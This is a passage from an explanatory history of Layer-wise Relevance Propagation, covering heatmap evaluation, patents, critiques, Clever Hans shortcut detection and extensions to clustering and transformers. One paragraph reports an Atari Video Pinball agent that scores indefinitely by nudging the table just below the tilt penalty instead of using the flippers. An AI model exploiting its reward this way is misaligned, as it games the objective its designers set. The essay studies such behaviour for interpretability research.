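For neural networks, the researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They chose it because people can easily judge evidence for and against a digit. For example, a vertical stroke supports "one", and so does the absence of a horizontal bar at the top, since a bar would make the digit a seven.

Their first network was small and reached an accuracy of 98.25%. They compared its heatmaps with maps of where each digit typically has ink in the training images. When they made a heatmap for a wrong class, positive relevance often fell on strokes that the digit shared with that class. The lower part of a two, for example, counted in favour of "six", but its upper arc counted so strongly against "six" that the total was negative.

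The later networks had three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons each. The researchers shifted the training digits by up to four pixels in each direction and added noise, so that the networks would learn shapes instead of fixed positions. They trained some networks for a million steps, to 99.2% accuracy, and others for only 10,000 steps, to about 97.0%. They also compared rectified linear units with neurons that use the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function. The explanations were similar across these networks, though they covered larger areas in the briefly trained network with rectified linear units.

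The clearest finding was that blank space can be evidence. In a four, the gap at the top was strong evidence for "four" and against "nine", because a stroke there would close the loop. The heatmaps could show this only because white pixels were coded as −1 and black ones as 1. Under the basic rule, a pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing and so gets no relevance. The way an image is encoded therefore partly determines what a heatmap can show.

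### The first pixel-flipping test

These heatmaps looked sensible but could still have misrepresented the network, so Bach and colleagues tested them by changing pixels and observing the network's output, a test now known as pixel flipping. Comparing the heatmaps with outlines of the objects would not have helped, because blank areas outside a digit can be real evidence.

The procedure has four steps:

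1. Compute the heatmap of a digit for a chosen class.
2. Rank the pixels by relevance.
3. Flip them in that order, turning black into white and white into black.
4. Record how the network's predictions change as the number of flipped pixels grows.

They applied it to the rectifier network with 99.2% accuracy and averaged the predictions over the test images, which by their count included 1,011 threes and 983 fours. Flipping the pixels with the highest relevance sharply lowered the prediction for the correct digit, even when they flipped only pixels outside the digit's strokes, and threes turned into eights. Flipping pixels with relevance close to zero had much less effect. This difference remained when they averaged over all ten digits.

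They also tested negative relevance by computing the evidence for a wrong class and flipping the pixels that counted against it. The network classified threes as eights at some intermediate stages of flipping. The procedure worked less well for turning fours into nines. It produced "a noisy blob on top of a stick", and the prediction for "nine" rose only moderately.

The test showed that the ranking reflected what this network responded to. The authors called the test only "semi-quantitative", and it produced curves rather than a single score for the quality of a heatmap. They conceded that digits mildly favoured their method, since a network can learn them well and may recognise them much as people do. Photographs would also be harder to alter, because a grey box hides a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

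The test also favoured the method for another reason. In a linear model, a pixel's relevance is its weight times its value, and flipping the pixel reverses the sign of that product. The score therefore falls by exactly twice the relevance, and no other order lowers it faster than flipping the most relevant pixels first. The experiment shows that the ranking stays useful in a nonlinear network while many pixels change, which is worth knowing but unsurprising.

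The paper also has no flipping curves for other explanation methods. A comparison with the gradient multiplied by the input would have been pointless, because the experiments used LRP's basic rule on a network of rectified linear units, where both methods give the same relevances. The results are evidence that LRP heatmaps beat a random order, but not that LRP was better than other methods.

### A network trained by others

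The last experiment used a 15-layer network that came already trained with Caffe, an open-source software package, and sorted photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet challenge, a large image recognition competition. The researchers did not retrain the network, and they could compute the heatmaps quickly on an ordinary processor. The experiment showed that LRP worked on a deep network the researchers had not built, so its results did not depend on special training.

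Some of the heatmaps were easy to accept. For an espresso cup, the rim and handle had high relevance, and the grey sweets beside it had little. For a black widow spider, the red spots and parts of the legs stood out as expected. The head also stood out, which surprised the authors because people hardly notice it, but they found the same pattern in other pictures of the species. For a tabby cat, some of the relevance fell on the road surface, which was similar to its fur in colour and texture.

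The paper also includes a check that LRP was not simply marking edges. In a picture of a table lamp in front of boldly patterned wallpaper, the wallpaper had many strong edges but received little relevance.

The choice of rule changed the heatmaps considerably. The epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance. With ε = 100 the heatmaps were coarser and less negative, while the alpha-beta rule produced mostly positive ones. The researchers explained these differences with an argument they had checked on only a few images. They had done the flipping test only on digits, so they had no measurement of which heatmap was most faithful to the network.

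They also printed two failures, both photographs of toilet paper, where the heatmaps highlighted nothing distinctive. The network's scores for toilet paper were already low, and they expected a weak classifier to give weak heatmaps. They may be right, but a user who sees a meaningless heatmap cannot tell from it whether the network or the explanation failed.

In the discussion, they named two further open problems. LRP processes one layer at a time without accounting for the layers still to come, so some relevance might reach a "dead-end" in the lower layers and be distributed at random. They also did not know how to judge a heatmap other than by looking at it, and offered pixel flipping as a starting point.

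### The patent on the neural network rules

On 20 March 2015, sixteen weeks before the paper appeared, the Berlin groups filed international patent application PCT/EP2015/056008 for the neural network part of the method. The applicants were the Fraunhofer Society and TU Berlin, and the inventors were the paper's authors except Klauschen.

The paper's declaration of competing interests is inconsistent about this application. It attributes the application to "the authors", then states that Bach, Montavon and Samek have no competing interests, although all three are among the application's five inventors.

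The US version of the patent application, *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2018), has 35 claims. The first covers any apparatus that passes relevance backward through a neural network by distributing each neuron's relevance over its inputs with a "distribution function". Only later claims require conservation, some with a tolerance of 5%. Read literally, the first claim would also fit contribution propagation, which Landecker and colleagues had presented in 2013. Other claims cover the epsilon and alpha-beta rules. In the application, the alpha-beta rule has a minus sign before β and the condition α − β = 1, so the paper's β = −1 corresponds to β = 1 there.

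The inventors' patent claims extend beyond images to video, sound, text and social networks. One claim covers a system that discards less information where relevance is high, which has an obvious use in video compression, HHI's traditional field. Another covers using relevance to find the important parts of a neural network and optimise it. The application, *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* (Canadian Intellectual Property Office, 2016), opens with the example of a bank that cannot explain why its software rates a customer as a bad credit risk.

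The European patent followed on 28 July 2021, according to the European Patent Office's *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Network* (2021). The office cited the PLOS ONE paper during the examination, but the paper appeared after the filing date and so could not count against the invention's novelty. The office's record also lists patents in Russia, Canada, South Korea, Japan, China and Brazil, but only the application for the United States. The granted patents may cover less than the US claims, since applicants often have to narrow their claims during examination.

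Neither these patent records nor the Berlin groups' own accounts of LRP mention a licensing deal. The method is nevertheless available in free software. In Fraunhofer's *A look inside neural networks*, Samek describes the groups' LRP software as "open-source". Their library iNNvestigate has a permissive BSD-2 licence, according to Ecosyste.ms' *iNNvestigate neural networks!*, and a software engineer, Bermúdez Schettino (2022), released another implementation, *rodrigobdz/lrp*, under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Both licences permit copying and changing the code, but neither expressly mentions patents. The availability of the code therefore doesn't settle whether a company using LRP in a product would also need permission from Fraunhofer and TU Berlin.

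## How did one method become a research programme by 2019?

The 2015 paper left three tasks unfinished: justifying its rules, measuring heatmap quality for photographs, and looking more closely at classifiers that seemed to rely on sky or wood instead of the object. By the end of the year, the same team, without Klauschen, had released a preprint on each.

### A Taylor expansion at every neuron

The LRP paper had presented Taylor expansion and layer-by-layer propagation as two separate approaches. Montavon, Bach and colleagues combined them in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), which appeared in a journal in 2017. A Taylor expansion needs a root, which is slow and sometimes impossible to find for a whole network. Deep Taylor decomposition uses a separate expansion for each neuron, and a simple formula can give the root for each one.

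The derivation starts with a small network in which one layer of ReLU neurons feeds an output that adds up their activations:

1. The output's relevance is its value, the sum of the activations a_k. Activations cannot be negative, so the only possible root is the point where all of them are zero. The output rises by 1 for each unit of a_k, so neuron k gets relevance R_k = a_k.
2. This relevance is itself a function of the inputs: R_k = max(0, Σ_i a_i w_ik + b_k).
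3. Starting from the actual inputs, move in some direction v until this function reaches zero. That point is the neuron's root.
4. A Taylor expansion at the root gives input i the share R_k · v_i w_ik / Σ_h v_h w_hk.

The direction v is a free choice, and each choice produces a different propagation rule. Take a neuron that computes 2x1 − x2, with both inputs equal to 1, no bias and a relevance of 1:

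| Direction of the search | Root (x1, x2) | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs towards zero | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | basic LRP rule |
| Along the weights, to the nearest root | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | w² rule |
| Only inputs with positive weights towards zero | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0 | z⁺ rule |

All three pairs of shares add up to 1, but only the last two contain no negative relevance. Montavon and his co-authors wanted heatmaps that were both conservative and free of negative values, which ruled out the basic rule. The w² rule was unsuitable for hidden layers because the nearest root might require a negative activation, which a ReLU neuron cannot produce. The z⁺ search avoids this. It only lowers inputs, never below zero, and it always finds a root as long as the bias is not positive, because switching off every input with a positive weight leaves nothing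 to push the sum above zero. The resulting rule uses only positive weights:

R_k · a_i w_ik⁺ / Σ_h a_h w_hk⁺

where w_ik⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. For hidden layers this is the alpha-beta rule of the LRP paper with α = 1 and β = 0. For the first layer, where the inputs are pixels, a similar rule takes into account the lowest and highest values a pixel can have.

In a deep network, a hidden neuron's relevance depends on the layers above it as well as on its own activation. Montavon and colleagues wrote this relevance as the activation times a factor representing those layers, and treated the factor as constant because it should depend only weakly on the neuron's inputs. With this approximation, the same derivation can be repeated layer by layer down to the pixels. They also trained a small extra model to predict the relevance, but the heatmaps were only about as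 good as those made without it.

### What the theory justified

Deep Taylor decomposition gave a mathematical reason for one setting of one LRP rule, but not for α = 2 and β = −1, the setting used in the 2015 experiments. That setting is designed to produce negative relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition requires positive heatmaps, and so assumes that nothing in the picture counts against the class. This assumption is awkward for LRP because the first LRP paper had emphasised that the method could show why a four is not a nine.

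The ban on positive biases was another restriction. The researchers could enforce it in networks they trained themselves, but not in the large image networks they downloaded, where they treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that could absorb relevance.

They tested the method on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. The network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 and ignore the other, which was always from 4 to 9. An ordinary Taylor expansion of the whole network lost a large part of the relevance, while deep Taylor decomposition conserved it, as the theory predicted. On photographs, deep Taylor decomposition also gave similar heatmaps for two networks, CaffeNet and GoogleNet.

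The paper's supplement contains a franker comparison with the older LRP rules, which needed different settings for different networks. Setting α = 2 and β = −1 worked well for CaffeNet but made the heatmaps for GoogleNet too sparse. But the LRP heatmaps were sharper and put less relevance on unimportant parts of the image. The authors could not explain this advantage and left it to future work. The best-justified rule therefore did not always give the best-looking heatmap, which made the need for an independent measure of quality more pressing.

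### A score for heatmaps

Pixel flipping suited black-and-white digits, but a colour photograph has no obvious opposite for each pixel. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced single pixels with regions of 9 by 9 pixels and flipping with random noise. Their procedure, which also reached a journal in 2017, still starts with the highest relevance and overwrites one region per step, but it condenses the resulting curve into a single number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

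AOPC = average over all images of [1/(L + 1)] · Σ_k (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k from 0 to L

where f(x⁽⁰⁾) is the score of the intact image and f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) the score after k steps. Suppose a score starts at 10. If one heatmap's ranking lowers it to 6 and then 4, the value is (0 + 4 + 6)/3, or about 3.3. If another's lowers it to 9 and then 7, the value is about 1.3. The first heatmap is better by this measure because it found the important regions sooner.

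The researchers compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, the deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus, and a random order. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. Other groups had trained both networks. For each image, the researchers overwrote 100 regions, almost 16% of the picture, and repeated this ten times to even out the effect of the noise.

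LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. Sensitivity analysis did worse than a random order on SUN397. Judging by compressed file size, LRP's heatmaps were also the simplest. They averaged 13 to 14 kilobytes, compared with 18 to 20 for deconvolution and 22 to 25 for sensitivity analysis.

This was much better evidence than the digit experiment because it involved photographs, competing methods and networks from elsewhere. Samek and colleagues also kept the LRP settings from the earlier paper instead of tuning them for the test. But LRP's inventors designed the test, and they left out an important competitor, the gradient multiplied by the input, which matches LRP's basic rule on a plain ReLU network. Much of LRP's lead over sensitivity analysis may come simply from keeping the gradient's sign and multiplying by the input, since sensitivity analysis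 does neither.

Noise is also a crude way to remove information, because a photograph with a hundred noisy squares looks unlike the training data, and the score may fall partly for that reason. Samek and his co-authors defended the choice by defining a region as relevant if replacing it in *arbitrary* ways lowers the score. The random baseline also helps control for this effect, because its images contain just as much noise.

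In December 2015, Bach, Montavon and colleagues used the test in *Analyzing Classifiers* to choose an LRP rule for another type of image classifier. The epsilon rule with ε = 100 gave the best heatmaps, although so large an ε breaks conservation, one of LRP's own principles. It beat an alternative that conserved all the relevance but ignored the signs of the contributions. The team then used the epsilon rule for the rest of the study.

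### A challenge from inside the group

Müller co-authored *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), which argues that LRP gives the wrong explanation even for a linear model. The team came from TU Berlin and Google Brain, Google's AI research group. The Berlin Big Data Center helped to fund the work, and the team thanked Montavon for discussions. The paper appeared at a conference in 2018.

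The argument rests on a model with two inputs. The first is the quantity of interest, y, plus a disturbance ε, and the second is ε alone. The model recovers y by subtracting the second input from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. If y = 1 and ε = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. LRP's basic rule assigns the inputs relevances of 3 and −2. But only the first input contains information about y, so according to Kindermans and his co-authors the correct relevances are 1 and 0. They called the informative part of the data the signal and the rest the distractor. It is impossible to tell the two apart from the weights alone, because the weights are set to cancel the distractor.

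Their alternative, PatternAttribution, learns the difference from data. For each neuron it estimates a "pattern" that describes how the inputs vary with the neuron's output y:

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

In the example, the first input rises one for one with y and the second is unrelated to y, so the pattern is (1, 0). Multiplying each weight by its pattern entry and by y gives relevances of 1 and 0. For ReLU neurons, the method estimates the pattern separately for cases where the neuron is active. It then runs an ordinary backward pass with each weight multiplied by its pattern entry.

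Whether LRP's 3 and −2 are wrong depends on what the explanation is for. The model uses the second input, so changing that input would change the output. A person debugging the model would want to know this, but PatternAttribution would give that input a zero. The −2 would mislead a scientist who wants to know where in the data the signal lies. PatternAttribution's mathematics came from neuroimaging, where researchers usually want to locate the signal.

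Kindermans and colleagues also ran a version of the Berlin perturbation test on VGG-16, replacing patches of ImageNet photographs with their average colour. PatternAttribution lowered the network's confidence fastest, by a large margin. But a simpler pattern that did not separate active from inactive cases did worse than LRP's basic rule on the deep network, even though it also solves the two-input example exactly, so being correct for linear models did not guarantee better heatmaps for deep ones. From the LRP family, the comparison included only the basic rule and the w² rule, not the z⁺ or alpha-beta rules that the Berlin groups preferred for most layers.

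Unlike LRP, the new method needs training data, and learning the patterns for VGG-16 took three to four hours on four graphics processors.

The dispute ended with PatternAttribution absorbed into the Berlin school's work. Kindermans and his co-authors themselves presented the method as an extension of deep Taylor decomposition, with the estimated distractor as the root. They pointed out that the theory allows infinitely many rules unless the root is fixed, and they proposed using the data to fix it. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) also describes PatternAttribution as a search for each neuron's root in the direction of its pattern, and shows how to add it to the Berlin groups' software.

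### Would the heatmap change if the network did?

The next challenge came from outside the Berlin group, from researchers at Google Brain and the University of California, Berkeley. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examined whether heatmaps depend at all on what a network has learned. It noted that a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, produces pictures that look much like some heatmaps.

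"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compares the new heatmaps with the original ones. The other trains a second network on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its heatmaps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. A heatmap that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the network learned.

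The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a relative of deconvolution, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. For the gradient multiplied by the input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. After they had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value was still similar. When they took the signs into account, the similarity vanished almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Adebayo and colleagues explained that the input dominates the product, especially in images with a black background, whose pixels are zero.

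Their main comparison did not include LRP, but they cited the proof that its epsilon rule equals the gradient multiplied by the input on ReLU networks without biases, so the mixed verdict extends to that rule. This is a serious warning for anyone who judges LRP heatmaps by eye, since a recognisable bird may come from the photograph and not from the network. The proof does not apply to the z⁺ and alpha-beta rules, so the verdict is little evidence about them.

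*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the results of these tests depend on the data. Its experiments used images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Even guided backpropagation passed in this setting. Its heatmaps highlighted the object that mattered for the task and differed from those of a random network. The original photographs may have been poor test cases because they usually contain a single prominent object, which a trained and an untrained network could both highlight.

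Binder, Müller, Samek and others gave the Berlin reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), which appeared at a conference in 2023. They made two main objections. The first was that uninformative, noisy heatmaps can score very well, because noise differs from any earlier heatmap. The second was that randomising from the top down leaves the activations in the lower layers unchanged. A strongly active neuron there will probably still contribute strongly to the output after the weights above it have been randomised, so even a faithful heatmap should change only to a limited extent.

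These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change, but a method whose heatmaps barely change at all still fails. The sanity checks therefore work as a minimum requirement.

### The horse and the copyright tag

The third line of work used heatmaps to find mistakes in classifiers, and produced LRP's best-known example. *Analyzing Classifiers* compared two classifiers that recognised 20 kinds of object in photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection. One was a deep network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, which refines the bag-of-words design by also recording how image regions deviate from the visual words they match.

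The deep network was better overall than the Fisher vector classifier, but the two were almost level on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones) of 81.6% and 80.5% respectively. The heatmaps showed the deep network's relevance on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's was almost entirely on a small, easily missed copyright tag in the bottom left corner. The Fisher vector classifier also relied on the water to recognise boats.

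To measure how much a classifier relied on an object's surroundings, Bach and colleagues divided the average positive relevance outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector classifier, especially for boats and aeroplanes.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues returned to the case with more evidence in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). Similar tags appeared in about a fifth of the collection's horse pictures, all from the same horse-themed website. The tags were in both the training and test images, so relying on them raised the test score. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the problem.

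The researchers named such classifiers after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. To confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, they edited the tag out of a horse picture, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. Across the test set, the classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with a tag than in those without one, while the deep network was largely unaffected.

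The horse example is stronger evidence than the sky and wood examples in the 2015 paper because the researchers altered the suspected cause and saw the answer change.

### Sorting heatmaps by strategy

Finding the tag took people who looked through heatmaps one by one, which is impractical for thousands of images. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which the 2019 paper introduced, groups the heatmaps so that a person has to inspect only a few clusters:

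1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to the same small size. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20 and added up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it. In the resulting table W, the entry w_ij is 1 if heatmap i is among the nearest neighbours of j or the other way round, and 0 otherwise.
4. Count the links of each heatmap, put the counts on the diagonal of a matrix D, and calculate the eigenvalues of L = D − W.
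5. Look for a jump in the sorted eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters, and a standard clustering algorithm then assigns the heatmaps to them.

The fifth step works because L has exactly one eigenvalue of zero for each group of heatmaps with no links to the rest. If four heatmaps form two separate pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second indicates two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes some of these eigenvalues small instead of zero. The researchers used a normalised version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes. They also used t-SNE to plot the heatmaps in two dimensions, with similar ones close together.

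SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies on horse pictures: one based on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The tag appears in a heatmap as a bright spot in a predictable place. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal it, because it covers only a few pixels and the photographs grouped by scene and colour.

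The horse result showed that SpRAy could find a flaw the researchers already knew about, but the aeroplanes were a harder test. The researchers had concluded in the earlier study that the deep network based its decisions on the objects themselves, and they had found no problem when they inspected its heatmaps for all 20 classes. SpRAy picked out a small cluster of aeroplane pictures in which the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded each picture by repeating its border pixels. In pictures of planes in flight, this produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane.

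They checked this by padding the pictures in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, random noise the most and sky blue the least. In pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue padding raised the score. Most of the relevance still fell on the planes, so the strips were only one cue among several, but the network might well have mistakenly detected aeroplanes in photographs of empty sky.

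Lapuschkin and colleagues called SpRAy semi-automated because a person still has to judge whether a strategy is wrong. That means inspecting the clusters, recognising that the classifier is using a hurdle to identify a horse, for example, and designing an experiment to confirm the suspicion. SpRAy can also miss an error that leaves no consistent pattern in the heatmaps, such as one caused by a cue that appears in a different place each time.

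### From photographs to games and brain signals

The 2019 paper also applied LRP to networks that had learned to play Atari video games. In *Video Pinball*, the heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers. The network had learned to steer the ball by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid the game's tilt penalty, and could keep scoring indefinitely. On a real pinball machine, a few such nudges would probably have ended the game. The paper compared this strategy to cheating but conceded that the network was doing exactly what its training rewarded.

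In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the Berlin group computed heatmaps at 200 stages of training and repeated the training six times. The heatmaps first highlighted the ball, then the paddle, and after about 40 to 50 rounds of training, the tunnel through which a skilled player sends the ball behind the wall. Other researchers had already seen networks dig this tunnel, but the group used the heatmaps to measure when the strategy emerged, a change that sensitivity analysis failed to detect.

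The researchers also applied the theoretical work to the games. The black background had the value zero, so the usual rules would have given it no relevance. The researchers therefore used the w² rule from deep Taylor decomposition in the lowest layer, because it depends on the weights and not on the pixel values. They used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in the layers above.

By then researchers had extended LRP from images to text, recordings of how people walk, and brain signals from EEG and fMRI. They had also written rules for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reads a sequence one element at a time.

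## How did the research change with newer kinds of models?

The original LRP rules suit networks whose neurons add up weighted inputs. Clustering algorithms have no neurons, and transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply activations by each other. The Berlin groups still aimed for conservation in both cases. They rewrote some models as ordinary networks and devised new rules for others.

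### Clustering models as networks

K-means, the best-known clustering algorithm, sorts unlabelled data into groups. It represents each group by a centre and assigns a new case to the group whose centre is nearest. In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019), Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues turned this calculation into a small neural network with exactly the same output, so that they could apply LRP to it without retraining the original model.

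The network's first layer compares the case's own cluster c with each rival cluster k by subtracting squared distances:

h_k = ‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μ_k) · x + ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

where x is the case and μ_c and μ_k are the two centres. The squares of x cancel, leaving weights times inputs plus a bias, which is what an ordinary neuron computes. The second layer takes a soft minimum of these values (a smooth version of the smallest one), because a case belongs to a cluster only if it is closer to that centre than to any other.

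LRP sends most of the relevance from the soft minimum to the closest rival, then divides it among the input features. Suppose the case is (1, 3), its own centre is (2, 1) and the only rival centre is (−2, 1). The squared distances are 5 and 13, so their difference, h, is 8. The weights are 8 and 0 and the bias is 0, so the first feature gets all 8 units of relevance. Although the case is far from both centres on the second feature, that feature gets no relevance because it does not help tell the clusters apart.

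The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with pixel flipping. It did better than the squared gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, which need equally little computation, but worse than two methods that first run a slow search for a nearby point on the cluster's boundary. The test favoured those two methods because it replaced pixels with values from the same boundary point.

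They also clustered messages from 20 mailing lists. The clusters matched the lists poorly, with a purity of only 45%, which would normally count as a failure. But the heatmaps showed that two messages from different lists were in the same cluster because of words such as "evidence", "court" and "warrant". Clusters with a low purity score can therefore still be meaningful, although a few examples cannot show that the whole clustering was good.

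### Clever Hans without labels

Anomaly detectors learn from normal cases and give unusual ones a high score. Factories use them to find defective products. *D2Neighbors*, a simple detector, scores an image by the soft minimum of its squared distances to training pictures of flawless products. Because the score is computed in two layers, first the distances and then the soft minimum, LRP can divide it among the nearest training pictures and then among the pixels where the image differs from them.

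*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported that every detector it examined was sometimes right for the wrong reason. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for the same fault in a wider range of models trained without task labels. They wrote that they had shown "for the first time" that such effects were widespread in unsupervised learning, though the 2020 paper had already made a large part of that case for anomaly detection.

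Their pixel heatmaps for D2Neighbors mostly marked the real defects, but some relevance fell on the background. To find out why, they added a "virtual layer" that converts the image into frequencies and back. This leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to frequencies, from broad shapes to very fine detail. The background relevance came mostly from fine detail unrelated to the defects.

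They then switched to better image-resizing software, which smooths out such detail. This improved the pictures but made the detector worse. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images before they reached the detector brought the F1 score back to 0.93. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 and recovered to 0.96 with the same blurring. This is strong evidence because the heatmaps pointed to a cause and changing it had the expected effect.

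The study also covered networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, on which other people build classifiers. A flaw in the representation can spread to all of these classifiers. Two images count as similar if the products of their matching entries add up to a large number. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, divides this sum among pairs of regions, one from each image. For example, if an entry is 2 for the first image and 3 for the second, it adds 6 to the sum. If a caption in each image produced those values, the pair of captions gets all 6.

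BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP, a medical network, matched pairs of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients by the writing on the scans. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 COVID-negative test images (40%) from one of its two data sources.

In tests on standard collections of everyday photographs, CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with their captions, relied on a logo to recognise garbage trucks. A classifier built on CLIP distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers put a logo on every picture. After they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy stayed at 85.0% even with the logo. The logo barely affected SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks that learn without captions, but they relied on people in pictures of fish. When every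 picture included people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

Kauffmann and colleagues blamed the training methods more than the data. For example, training a network to match pictures with captions rewards it for reading text in the pictures. Their explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from captioned pictures collected from the internet, so the comparison does not fully separate the method from the data.

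### Where transformers break conservation

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Its attention layers then mix the tokens:

y_j = Σ_i p_ij x_i

where x_i is an input token, y_j an output token and p_ij the attention weight, which sets how much of token i goes into token j. In an ordinary layer, the weights are fixed after training. Here the network calculates them anew for every text, from the tokens themselves.

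*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration between Tel Aviv University and the TU Berlin group, examined whether conservation holds in transformers. It started with the gradient multiplied by the input, which gives the same result as LRP's basic rule on a plain ReLU network, and found that conservation fails at two components of a transformer.

In attention, the input enters the calculation twice, once as the token and once through the attention weight. In the simplest case, y = x · x, an input of 3 gives an output of 9. The gradient is 6, so multiplying it by the input gives 18, twice the output. In a real attention layer, the error depends on how the attention scores and the tokens vary together, so some layers count for too much in the explanation and others too little.

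The other is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by the standard deviation. It turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1). Since scaling the input up doesn't change the output, the gradient multiplied by the input adds up to zero. In practice, a small constant in the denominator keeps the sum slightly above zero. With a variance of 1 and a constant of 0.000001, about a millionth of the relevance remains.

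Ali and her co-authors fixed this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Both components then become linear layers, and the basic rule works. In the example, the first output is (x1 − x2)/2, so the inputs contribute 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1. Programmers only need to stop the gradient at these points and then multiply the gradient by the input as usual.

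The researchers tested this on nine data sets of texts, digits and molecules. For texts, they started with an empty sentence, added words in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the model became confident in the right answer. On SST-2 film reviews, the plain gradient method scored 0.847. Fixing only attention raised this to 0.855, fixing only normalisation to 0.907, and fixing both to 0.908. The combination was best on all nine data sets, but most of the improvement came from normalisation. On a second collection of reviews, fixing only attention made the result slightly worse.

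When LRP treats the attention weights as constants, it cannot explain why the model gave one token more weight than another. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) also points out that early versions for transformers applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks, leaving out the ordinary neurons between them.

### Rules for attention

At Fraunhofer HHI, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) wanted relevance to flow through the attention weights too. In *AttnLRP*, they used the Taylor expansions of deep Taylor decomposition to derive a rule for each operation.

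For a product of two activations, each factor gets half the relevance. If 2 × 3 = 6 and the product has relevance 6, each factor gets 3, whereas the gradient multiplied by the input would give each of them 6. Equal shares also follow from the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint gain, because neither factor achieves anything without the other. An attention layer adds up many such products, so the relevance of each output is first divided among the products by the epsilon rule and then halved:

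R(p_ij) = Σ_d p_ij x_id · R(y_jd) / (2 y_jd + ε)

Here d runs over the entries in a token's list of numbers. A matching formula gives the other half to the tokens.

The attention weights come from a function called softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The rule for score i is

R_i = s_i (R′_i − p_i Σ_j R′_j)

where s_i is the score, p_i the weight it produces, and R′ the relevance that has arrived at the weights. Scores of 1.1 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has 0, the first score gets 1.1 × (1 − 0.75), or about 0.27, and the second gets nothing. The remaining 0.73 goes to a bias.

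Achtibat and colleagues defended this loss by pointing out that softmax has something like a built-in bias, since it produces equal weights even when all scores are zero. They counted the bias as an extra neuron, as the 2015 paper had done, so on their reading relevance is still conserved. For normalisation, they kept the earlier remedy and added a derivation.

They tested the rules by removing parts of the input, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measuring the area between the two curves. A larger area is better. The language model was LLaMa 2 with 7 billion parameters.

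| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia |
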